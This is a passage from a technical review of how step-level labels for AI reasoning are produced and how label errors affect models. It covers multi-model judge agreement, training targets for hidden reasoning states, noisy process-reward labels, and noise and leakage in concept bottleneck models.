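One remedy is to ask several different models. Liu tested this on final answers by having four models from different families solve each problem once, independently, and taking the most common answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this four-model vote was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a majority vote among 32 attempts by a single model.

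The panel did better because different models make less similar mistakes, though their errors are still correlated. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families.

Liu also used the panel's answers instead of an answer key to select training solutions, much as STaR selects them with a real key. For solvers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this gave most of the improvement that correct answers would have given.

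When all four models gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The unanimous mistakes on GPQA often came from a convention that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

These results may be too optimistic for step verdicts. If four models get a competition problem wrong, they will often give four different numbers, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. A verdict on a step is either "correct" or "incorrect", so judges who are wrong about it always agree with one another. Liu's formula for shared errors shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the average accuracy of *M* judges and ρ the correlation between their errors. For a yes-or-no verdict, the probability that all of them are wrong is

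$$P(\text{all wrong}) = \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The table applies this to four judges, each right 80% of the time. The middle row uses the correlation Liu measured for answers, which may differ from the correlation for step verdicts.

| Correlation between errors | All four agree | All four are wrong | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
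| 0 | 41% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.47 | 69% | 6.4% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |

As judge models become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the labels are accurate unless someone has checked a sample of them against an independent source.

Studies of judges that grade answers rather than steps have found that the judges' verdicts are strongly correlated. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and never did meaningfully better than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the other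 graders' confident errors. This could be because both types picked up the same habits in training, or because the human raters followed unstated conventions that neither type of judge had learned.

Some labeling methods treat agreement among labelers as a measure of reliability. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for biological reasoning, collects yes-or-no labels for each step from several labelers and scores the labels' reliability as 1 minus their variance. Five identical labels score 1, whether they are all right or all wrong, and a four-to-one split scores 0.84. A second measure checks whether the labelers judge similar steps consistently, but a systematic mistake would pass that check too.

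Zhao and colleagues used agreement more cautiously, to decide how much human checking each trace needed. Two models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, labeled every step of the audio traces. If the models disagreed on a trace, two people labeled it independently, and a third settled any remaining differences. People reviewed only a random sample of 200 of the traces on which the models agreed completely.

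In that sample, the two human reviewers agreed on the positions of errors over 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' shared labels are reliable, but the figure measures how often the reviewers agreed with each other, not with the models. It suggests that these traces were easy to judge consistently, but doesn't show how often the models had judged them correctly.

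### How current judges compare with people

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 11 models on the finished audio benchmark, with 74.8 for identifying all the faulty steps in a trace and 63.5 for finding the first one. Random verdicts would score 44.2 and 2.6. The reference labels came partly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family. If the two models share mistakes that the human reviewers missed, repeating those mistakes raises Gemini 3 Flash's score.

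In a more recent comparison, from October 2026, a model appears to have matched people. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two people label 42 failed attempts by AI agents at reasoning tasks. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time on average, and the people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time.

The model and the annotators labelled whole attempts rather than individual steps. They answered 17 yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether it contained a reasoning error anywhere, repeated itself without progress or ran out of budget. The model also had the reference answer and knew that the attempt had failed, which makes the task easier than judging a new solution. Most of the 17 problems were absent from most attempts, so much of the agreement consists of shared "no" answers. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was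 only 0.472, which implies that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

Zhou and colleagues also report 90.9% agreement between the same model and the majority of human annotators on labels for individual steps. Those labels record what a step does, such as using a tool or verifying a result. A step that checks whether 481 is prime and wrongly concludes that it is would still be labeled as verification.

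## Turning written steps into targets for hidden states

Nobody can observe the correct activations for a hidden step, so researchers have to build its label from a written step. The label then contains any errors from the written step's source, plus errors introduced by the conversion.

In most of these models, the hidden steps form a chain. The model reads the question, and its last layer produces a vector, *z*₁. The model takes this vector as its next input, in the place where a word would normally go, and produces *z*₂. After *K* such steps, it switches back to text and writes the answer. In a simplified version of Wei and colleagues' notation:

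$$z_k = H(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}) \qquad a \sim p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

*H* is the model's last hidden state after it has read everything in the brackets. With two hidden steps for the book problem, we want *z*₁ to represent 1200 pages and *z*₂ to represent 60 days, but nothing in the equations requires this.

### Training on the answer alone

The simplest approach is to let the answer loss shape the vectors, since training backpropagates errors in the answer to *z*₁. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using six hidden states as steps. Trained on GSM8K-Aug word problems, the model reached 18.3% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for a model with no hidden steps and 43.1% for one that wrote its steps out. A larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 33.8% with hidden steps and 33.0% without them. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, GPT-2 scored 78.6%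 with or without hidden steps.

Chen and colleagues then measured the gradient at each hidden state, which shows how strongly a small change in that state would affect the answer loss. The first state had a large gradient and the other five had much smaller ones. The validation loss fell early in training and later rose. They conclude that the model relies on its early states because the later ones get too little signal to learn part of the computation. However, a state that the answer doesn't depend on will also have a small gradient, so the small gradients could be a result of the model not using the later states as well as a cause.

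### Replacing written steps in stages

Coconut uses the written steps as a temporary support. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, begin with ordinary written solutions. At each later stage, they delete one more written step from the front and put hidden states in its place. With one state per step, the book problem goes through three stages:

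| Stage | What follows the question | Text that the loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 400 = 1200, 1200 / 20 = 60, answer | Both steps and the answer |
| 1 | *z*₁, 1200 / 20 = 60, answer | The second step and the answer |
| 2 | *z*₁, *z*₂, answer | The answer |

The model has to write "1200 / 20 = 60" after the first line, "3 × 400 = 1200", is deleted, which is easier if *z*₁ contains 1200. The loss never compares *z*₁ with the deleted line. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective pushes a state to help predict what comes next, not to compress the deleted text. The model can also work out 1200 again from the question while it writes the second step, so it can do without *z*₁.

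With GPT-2, this training reached 34.1% on GSM8K, while training only on the last stage reached 14.4%. Part of the gain comes from the schedule rather than the hidden states, since the same stages gave 21.6% with no hidden states and 24.1% with a fixed filler token in place of each state.

Small details of the schedule, such as resetting the optimizer at each stage, also affect the results. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, which become outdated when a hidden step replaces a written one. Chen and colleagues' version of the method scored 31.2% with the resets and 24.7% without them.

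### Matching a teacher's state

In CODI, the target is a state of the model itself when it can see the written steps. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model on two tasks. As the teacher, it reads the question and the correct written steps before it answers. As the student, it produces six hidden states and then answers. The loss compares the two at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", across all *M* layers of the model:

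$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{(l)}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

Here *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation vector in layer *l*. Training treats the teacher's activations as fixed, so this loss changes only the student's. Shen and colleagues argue that written steps shift the activations at the colon, and that the student can learn to produce the same shift without the text. The six hidden states have no labels. Any correction to the first must pass back through the other five, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge may make training harder.

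A correct written step can make the target worse if the teacher can copy the answer from it. Shen and colleagues therefore leave out the last step of every trace. In the book problem, the teacher is given 3 × 400 = 1200 but not 1200 / 20 = 60, so it has to compute the 60 by the time it reaches the colon. If the last step stayed in, the teacher could copy the 60, and its activations would reflect the copying rather than the calculation. GPT-2 scored 43.7% when they dropped the last step and 31.7% when they kept it, compared with 24.5% without the matching loss.

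### Decoding each step from its own state

SIM-CoT gives each hidden state its own label. Its decoder writes each step from the matching state, one token (a word, number or symbol) at a time, so the step loss is a sum over tokens:

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{L_k} \log p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1})$$

Here *y*ₖ,ₜ is the *t*-th token of step *k*, and *L*ₖ is the number of tokens in the step. When the decoder predicts a token during training, it receives the correct earlier tokens of the same step, even if it would have predicted different ones.

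To apply this to the book problem, suppose that each number and symbol is one token and that the decoder gives the correct tokens these made-up probabilities:

| State | Probability of each correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | 3 (0.80), × (0.90), 400 (0.80), = (0.99), 1200 (0.95) | 0.61 |
| *z*₂ | 1200 (0.50), / (0.90), 20 (0.80), = (0.99), 60 (0.95) | 1.08 |

The step loss is about 1.70. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer, 60, the answer loss is 0.11. With both terms given a weight of 1, the total is about 1.80.

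The largest contribution, 0.69, comes from the 1200 at the start of the second step. The decoder doesn't see the first step at this point, so it can get the number only from *z*₂. Training can reduce this error by changing how the model computes *z*₂, or by changing *z*₁, which is one of the inputs to *z*₂.

The 1200 at the end of the first step is a weaker test of *z*₁, because the decoder already has "3 × 400 =" as input and, as a full language model, may be able to do the multiplication itself. A low loss on this step shows that *z*₁ identifies the right calculation, but not necessarily that it contains the result.

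Adding these labels to Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that wrote out its steps. The gains over CODI were smaller, from 42.0% to 42.6% with GPT-2 and from 61.1% to 64.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model scored 71.7% when it wrote out its steps.

Larger decoders made the results worse. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with CODI scored 52.7% without a decoder, 56.1% with a decoder of its own size and 50.0% with one of 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder's representations don't fit the smaller model's. A stronger decoder may also be better at guessing a plausible step from a vague hidden state, so training would do less to make the state precise.

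### Matching a summary of the words

CoLaR, which Tan and colleagues described in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (2025), uses compressed representations of the written tokens as targets. Chen and colleagues group it with methods that move a hidden state toward a vector computed from the step. In their own test of this approach, the target is the average of the step's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input:

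$$L_{\text{match}} = \lVert z_k - \bar{e}_k \rVert^2$$

Here *ē*ₖ is the average for step *k*. They compared this target with a decoding target like SIM-CoT's, using GPT-2 throughout. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without Coconut's stages.

| Added target | Trained on answers only | Trained in stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 31.2 |
| Average embedding | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Decoding the step | 18.2 | 34.9 |

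The average embedding lowered accuracy in both columns, and decoding helped only with staged training. Staged training with decoding reached 39.1% accuracy when each step had two hidden states instead of one, so a single vector may be too small to hold everything a step requires.

### Labeling every position in a looped transformer

In the more recent *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) give each step far more room by placing six blocks of 25 positions between the question and the answer. They use a looped transformer, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. It makes six passes over all 150 positions, and each pass builds on the output of the one before. Each pass updates all the positions together, so the running time depends mostly on the number of passes.

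After the last pass, the model's own output layer has to predict the *j*-th token of step *i* from position *j* of block *i*:

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \log p(y_{i,j} \mid h_{i,j})$$

Here *h*ᵢ,ⱼ is the vector at that position, and *N* is the number of labeled tokens. For the book problem, the first five positions of block 1 have the labels 3, ×, 400, = and 1200. The output layer doesn't receive the preceding label tokens, so it can't calculate 1200 from "3 × 400 =" as SIM-CoT's decoder might. It has to predict 1200 from the vector at the fifth position alone.

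With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this method, called LOTUS, scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for writing out the steps and 62.3% for CODI with SIM-CoT's labels. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than writing out the steps. When the steps were full sentences rather than equations, LOTUS scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for writing them out, and was 6.9 times faster.

The labels account for only part of this. The same looped model scored 63.3% without them, although the written steps had still shaped its training through Coconut-style stages. Accuracy also fell, to 49.7%, when each block had one position instead of 25.

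### Steps paired with the wrong state

All these conversions preserve errors in the written source. One GSM8K problem asks how many vacuum cleaners a saleswoman started with. Fan and colleagues point out that its reference solution gives 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, then the answer 18, omitting the multiplication by 3/2 that takes 12 to 18. Targets computed from the two written steps therefore can't teach a model the missing one.

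Other errors arise when researchers pair step *k* with state *k*, because the model may divide the work differently. In another problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses three for breakfast and four for baking, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution has two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The looped model's first three blocks instead begin with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. This reasoning is correct, but the reference steps appear one block late, so the training loss would penalize most of it.

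CODI's states show a different mismatch. Shen and colleagues projected the states onto the vocabulary and found that those that gave an intermediate result alternated with those that gave nothing meaningful. They suggest that the model may need more than one pass for each calculation. If so, assigning one step to each state in order would soon attach labels to the wrong states.

### A fixed number of states

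Most of these methods fix the number of hidden states in advance, although some problems take one step and others take more than six. In Hao and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, two hidden states replace each of the first three steps. The last stage removes any further steps all at once, without adding states to replace them. The looped model has six blocks, which are enough for 99% of the problems. For longer problems, it writes out the remaining steps.

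Wei and colleagues report that on short problems, their model's spare hidden states just repeat the final answer, and they omit these states from their illustrations. The repetition may be harmless, but it makes the model's reasoning harder to read, because a state can contain the answer without having helped to produce it.

Using more hidden states for every problem can make training unstable without step labels. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of hidden steps in Coconut from three to five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In a failed model, the average distance between states was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a normal one. The states had become nearly identical, and most decoded to numbers and hardly any to operators. With SIM-CoT's labels, the average distance was 32.8, and training remained stable with eight hidden steps.

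### Information lost from the target

An average of token embeddings does not depend on the order of the tokens. The equations 1200 / 20 = 60 and 1200 / 60 = 20 contain the same tokens, so they have the same average, although only the first answers the question about the author.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving a model the exact averages for the correct steps in place of hidden states. The model scored 41.2%, slightly below the 43.1% of a model that had to write the steps itself and could get them wrong. That is a poor result, because a model that could read the correct steps as text would often only need to copy the last number.

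Even so, lost information explains only part of the failure. The model trained to match the averages scored 23.2%, far below the 41.2% possible with the averages themselves. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the squared distance's weak control over direction, but the matching loss may also have interfered with what the states would otherwise have learned from the stages.

### One wording as the only correct one

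A decoding target specifies one exact string. Suppose that, given *z*₁, the decoder predicts "400 × 3 = 1200" and gives 400 a probability of 0.9 as the first token. The label starts with 3, which can have a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss for this token is at least 2.3, more than the entire step loss in the earlier example. The loss would be just as high if the decoder had given the 0.9 to a wrong number.

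Fan and colleagues measured the effect of such labels on the looped model. For 341 training questions with a second valid solution that was absent from the training data, they looked for each solution's intermediate numbers in the hidden states. They scored each number at the position where it appeared most strongly. Numbers found only in the labeled solution had an average loss of 0.07, equivalent to a probability of about 93%. Numbers found only in the other solution had an average loss of 4.28 (about 1.4%), and unrelated numbers had an average loss of 8.16 (about 0.03%).

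The paper emphasizes that the unlabeled solutions did much better than chance, with 64% of their numbers among the top five candidates somewhere in the hidden states. But the gap between 93% and 1.4% shows how strongly training favored the labeled solutions. The comparison uses training questions, so some of that gap is probably memorization. On test questions, the model sometimes takes a different route from the reference solution. In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The reference solution first counts nine sprints, while the model's first two blocks begin with 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, which is also correct.

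A single written step may be an especially poor target if a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once. Hao and colleagues found signs of this when they tested their model, Coconut, on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about finding a path through invented categories. In one puzzle, Coconut gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first hidden step, then gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch after the second. Training on a label that names one step would penalize the model for keeping both options open. However, keeping them open doesn't seem essential to solving the puzzles, since the same staged training without hidden states scored 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with Coconut's 97.0%.

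### Recoverable steps and accuracy

To compare the information in the hidden states, Chen and colleagues froze their trained models and trained a probe to write each step from the corresponding state. The probe's loss, *L*ₚᵣₒbₑ, puts a lower limit on the information that state *z*ₖ contains about step *s*ₖ:

$$I(z_k; s_k) = H(s_k) - H(s_k \mid z_k) \ge H(s_k) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information and *H* the entropy, or uncertainty. The entropy of the written steps is the same for every model, so a lower probe loss guarantees a higher minimum amount of information about them in the hidden states. A high loss is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract. Chen and colleagues used several kinds of probe and got the same ranking of models from each. The table gives the results for a small two-layer transformer.

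| Training | Probe loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stages and decoding | 0.375 | 34.9% |
| Stages | 0.722 | 31.2% |
| Answers and decoding | 0.775 | 18.2% |
| Answers only | 0.824 | 18.3% |
| Answers and average embedding | 1.049 | 13.1% |
| Stages and average embedding | 1.097 | 23.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information preserved in the hidden states sets an upper limit on accuracy. The two best models fit this, but the model in the last row has the least recoverable information in its hidden states and still beats all three models trained without stages. The rank correlation between low probe loss and high accuracy is 0.6, which is weak evidence with only six models. Larger differences in probe loss also don't reliably come with larger differences in accuracy. The models in the second and third rows have similar probe losses but differ by 13 points in accuracy, while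 those in the first and second rows differ much more in probe loss but by less than four points in accuracy.

On ProntoQA, the staged model also had a lower probe loss than the model trained on answers alone (0.434 vs. 0.546) and higher accuracy (97.4% vs. 78.6%). This agrees with the general trend but adds only one more pair of models.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the models use the steps, because staged training could independently make the steps easier to recover and the answers more accurate. The model in the first row was also trained on nearly the same task as the probe's, since its training rewarded a decoder for writing each step from the model's hidden state. Among the models trained without stages, the decoding target made the steps slightly easier to recover but didn't improve accuracy.

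## What wrong labels do to a model's internal representations

A network makes similar predictions for steps that it represents in similar ways. What it learns about a group of similar steps therefore depends on how many of them have the label "right". Suppose a share *q* of the steps in a group are correct, and labeling errors flip each label with probability *e*. The share with the label "right" is then

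$$\tilde{q} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e = e + (1-2e)q$$

With *e* at 0.2, 74% of the steps are labeled "right" in a group where 90% are correct, and 38% are labeled "right" in a group where 30% are correct. Both shares move toward one half but neither crosses it, so a network that learned them exactly would still accept steps from the first group and reject steps from the second.

Now suppose the errors all go in one direction. Every correct step is labeled "right", but so are half of the wrong steps. In the group where 30% of steps are correct, 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 65% are now labeled "right", and the network would learn to accept steps from that group.

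More data helps in only one of the two cases. The table shows the chance that most labels in the 30% group are "right".

| Labels in the group | 20% random flips | Half of wrong steps labeled "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.9% |

Extra labels bring the observed share closer to 38% under random flips, which makes the correct verdict more certain, or closer to 65% under bias, which makes the false verdict more certain. Random flips still increase the number of labels needed, because a flip rate of *e* multiplies the share's distance from one half by 1 − 2*e*. Reaching the same certainty therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

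If the bias were the same for every kind of step, the groups would keep their order and a stricter threshold could undo it. Bias that varies between kinds of step can change the order. If 30% of the steps in a group are correct and labeled "right", and 80% of its wrong steps are also labeled "right", then 86% of the group has that label. That is more than in an accurately labeled group where 80% of the steps are correct. Monte Carlo labels can err in this uneven way because, as Xie and colleagues point out, their errors depend on what the sampling model does next.

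### How a false label changes the gradient

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, from February 2026, examines what label errors do during training. The paper treats the reward model's verdict as a logistic regression on the hidden vector φ at the end of a step. With weights *w*, the predicted chance that the step is right is *q*_w = σ(*w*·φ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *Y* is 1 for the label "right" and 0 for "wrong", the gradient for the weights is

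$$g = (q_w - Y)\,\phi$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong step a 0.3 chance of being right. The factor in front of φ is 0.3 with the true label and −0.7 with the false one, so the false label reverses the direction of the update and more than doubles its size. In a full network, the same factor multiplies the gradient that flows back into φ, so a false label also pushes the hidden vector in the wrong direction. The paper's analysis holds φ fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

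The paper then asks how large the gradients are when the weights are already ideal. For a step with a true chance *q* of being right, the average squared size with accurate labels, and with labels flipped at rate *e*, is

$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[(1-4e)\,q(1-q) + e\big]\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The paper measures how informative a step is by *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest for steps about which even an ideal model is unsure. With accurate labels, this factor is 0.25 for a step at *q* = 0.5 and 0.09 for one at *q* = 0.9. When 20% of labels are flipped, the factors become 0.25 and 0.218, so a step that carries little information causes updates nearly as large as one that carries a lot. When 25% are flipped, the *q*(1 − *q*) term disappears.

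Flips also change the average gradient at the ideal weights from zero to *e*(2*q* − 1)φ, which is 0.16φ for the step at 0.9. This moves the model toward the less confident prediction of 0.74. The formulas hold only for symmetric flips, so they don't describe labels that are wrong more often in one direction.

The paper uses the analysis to explain why extra Monte Carlo data improved the model so little. Its training set has 3.17 million steps from 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 rollouts per step. InternVL2.5-8B, a vision-language model, reached an F1 of 65.1 at judging human-labeled steps after training on the full set, and 63.3 after training on a random 5%. The analysis gives an upper bound on the model's error, with one term that shrinks as data grows and another that depends on gradient noise and the number of updates. If the noise term dominates, more data hardly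 helps. But the paper doesn't measure the constants in this bound, and the gains would also level off if the dataset were full of near-duplicate easy solutions.

### Positive labels with very few successes

In this dataset, one successful rollout out of 16 is enough for a positive label. The paper models each step as having an unknown success rate *r* and calls a positive label unreliable if *r* is below a threshold τ. It uses a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* for the success rates across steps. After *k* successes in *N* rollouts, the chance that the label is unreliable is

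$$P(r < \tau \mid k) = I_\tau(a+k,\; b+N-k)$$

where *I* is the cumulative Beta distribution. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and τ is 0.25, this chance is 95% after one success and about 1% after eight. This is the reasoning behind the paper's claim that such labels act like flipped ones.

Such a label can still be correct if the problem is hard. Stricter cutoffs lowered the reward model's F1 from 65.1 to 64.3 when a positive label required two successes, and to 63.0 when it required three. Training on the raw success rates gave an F1 of 61.5.

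Instead of relabeling these steps, the paper's method avoids solutions that contain many of them. It ranks each solution by

$$\text{score} = \big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big)\,R$$

where *p* is the share of steps with positive labels, *R* is the average success rate of those steps, and α is a small constant, set to 0.05. A solution with four positive and two negative steps and an *R* of 0.7 scores 0.19. An entirely positive solution with an *R* of 0.95 scores only 0.05. The ranking needs no new rollouts.

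| Training data | F1, InternVL2.5-8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |

A selected tenth of the data was enough for one model, while the other needed a quarter. Avoiding doubtful positive labels explains only part of this result. With InternVL, a quarter of the data chosen mainly for mixed labels scored 64.7, while a quarter chosen only for high success rates scored 62.8, less than a random quarter. The quarter with the lowest success rates scored 64.2, also more than the random quarter, even though it had the most doubtful positive labels. Negative labels made up 12.6% of its steps, compared with 3.6% in the random quarter. A shortage of error examples seems to have hurt this reward model more than doubtful positive labels did.

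### Networks with one labeled layer

These experiments measure a reward model's verdicts and leave its hidden vectors unexamined. Image researchers have studied the hidden layer directly in concept bottleneck models, which have one intermediate layer with a label for every unit. As *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines them, a network *g* maps an input to scores for a list of concepts, and a second network *f* computes the answer from those scores:

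$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "has a red wing" and "has a hooked beak", and the answer is the species. The concept scores are like hidden steps with step labels, except that the model computes them all at once. A user can replace a wrong score with the true value and see whether the answer improves.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, *g* and *f* both learn from the concept labels, so *f* receives the scores from *g* only at test time. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both together, and λ again sets the weight of the concept error.

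### Random errors in the concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels in two image collections, one with 200 bird species and 112 concepts and the other with 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. With independent training, accuracy on the birds fell from 74.3% to 57.7% at 10% noise. At 30% noise it was 23.3%, a loss of 51 percentage points, while accuracy on the animals fell by 9.4 points, from 86.5% to 77.1%. Errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as errors in both concept and class labels.

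Random flips leave most labels correct, so with unlimited data the damage should be small. The bird dataset has only about 30 training photographs per species, while the animal dataset has roughly 750 images per category. That may be why the flips did less damage on the animal dataset, though it also has fewer categories to confuse.

Flips are especially damaging for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of the images, a flip rate of 10% produces about two false "present" labels for every true one. At 40%, about 93% of the "present" labels are false. Park and colleagues suggest that noise hides rare but informative concepts. About 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than average, and they call these susceptible. At 40% noise, the model scored 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the species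 decision were all susceptible.

The effect on the final answer depended heavily on the training method. The table gives percent accuracy on the birds. Independent and sequential training use the same concept predictor.

| Flipped labels | Concepts, independent or sequential | Species, independent | Species, sequential | Concepts, joint | Species, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 75.2 |
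| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 59.3 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 47.0 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 50.1 |

At 30% noise, sequential training identified twice as many species correctly as independent training, although their concept scores were identical. Much of the 51-point loss therefore comes from how *f* learned to use the concepts rather than from the concept layer. When every concept was corrected by hand at 40% noise, accuracy still reached only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels, which confirms that *f* was damaged.

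With noisy labels, joint training produced the most correct answers but the fewest correct concept predictions. At 40% noise, the joint model identified the species correctly half the time, although only 57.3% of its concept predictions were right. On the animal dataset, its answer accuracy was still 81.7%, while its concept accuracy was 57.4%. The answer loss kept the concept layer useful for predicting the answer even as the layer's scores stopped matching the concepts.

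Park and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors for photographs of three bird species. With clean labels, each species formed a cluster. Wrong concept labels scattered the clusters, while wrong class labels barely disturbed them. The plots use t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. The difference may also come from the setup, because the main experiments used independent training, in which class labels never reach the concept predictor and so can't change its vectors.

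A measure of how well the representations align with the true concepts supports the plots. On the bird dataset, it fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%.

In a small experiment, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the concepts for each bird species. Its labels had a similarity of only 21.8% to the human ones, yet a model trained on them reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% when 10% of labels were flipped at random. This is probably because ChatGPT's labels were the same for every photograph of a species. If "hooked beak" is wrong for all gulls, the concept still helps to identify gulls, but its score no longer reliably indicates whether a bird has a hooked beak. Measuring answer accuracy can therefore fail to reveal consistent errors that make a hidden layer's concept scores meaningless.

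### Remedies for noisy concept labels

Park and colleagues tried two remedies. One is sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

The idea is that fitting individual false labels tends to require finely tuned weights. On the bird dataset, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise. It also raised accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, so it seems to improve training generally rather than specifically counteract noise. At 40% noise, it raised accuracy only from 4% to 5%.

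In the other remedy, a person corrects the concepts whose scores are closest to one half. At 20% noise, correcting five of these concepts per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, and correcting ten raised it to 82.0%. Correcting five concepts chosen at random raised it to only 56.2%. However, someone has to supply the true values every time the model is used. At 40% noise, accuracy was only 10.7% even with ten corrections, perhaps because *f* no longer used the corrected scores properly.

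### Extra information in accurate scores

Even accurate concept labels don't fully control what a concept layer represents. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model's score for "has a red wing" is 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. Both scores count as correct, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it predict "male".

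The concept loss penalizes a representation for missing information about the concept, but not for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as the difference between a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about the concept, and a minimal one, which keeps nothing else.

Leakage is most useful to a model when the list of labels is incomplete. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using one of ten medical concepts at a time. Models given the true value of a single concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Jointly trained models using one concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 with all ten. The single score must have carried information about the grade that its label did not contain.

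In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used an artificial task where the answer was "yes" if at least two of three quantities were positive, but the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875 (the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, with ties counting half). The jointly trained model reached 0.999. The model's score for each labeled quantity also predicted the unlabeled one with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three quantities were independent in the data. Adding a free unit for the missing quantity didn't fix this, because the unit didn't consistently learn it.

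Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten fours and fives on a set of digits that contained neither, so every label was "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the first one's two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, while the labels alone would allow only 50%. Each score reflects how close an image lies to the boundary of "four" or "five", which depends on the digit shown.

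### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

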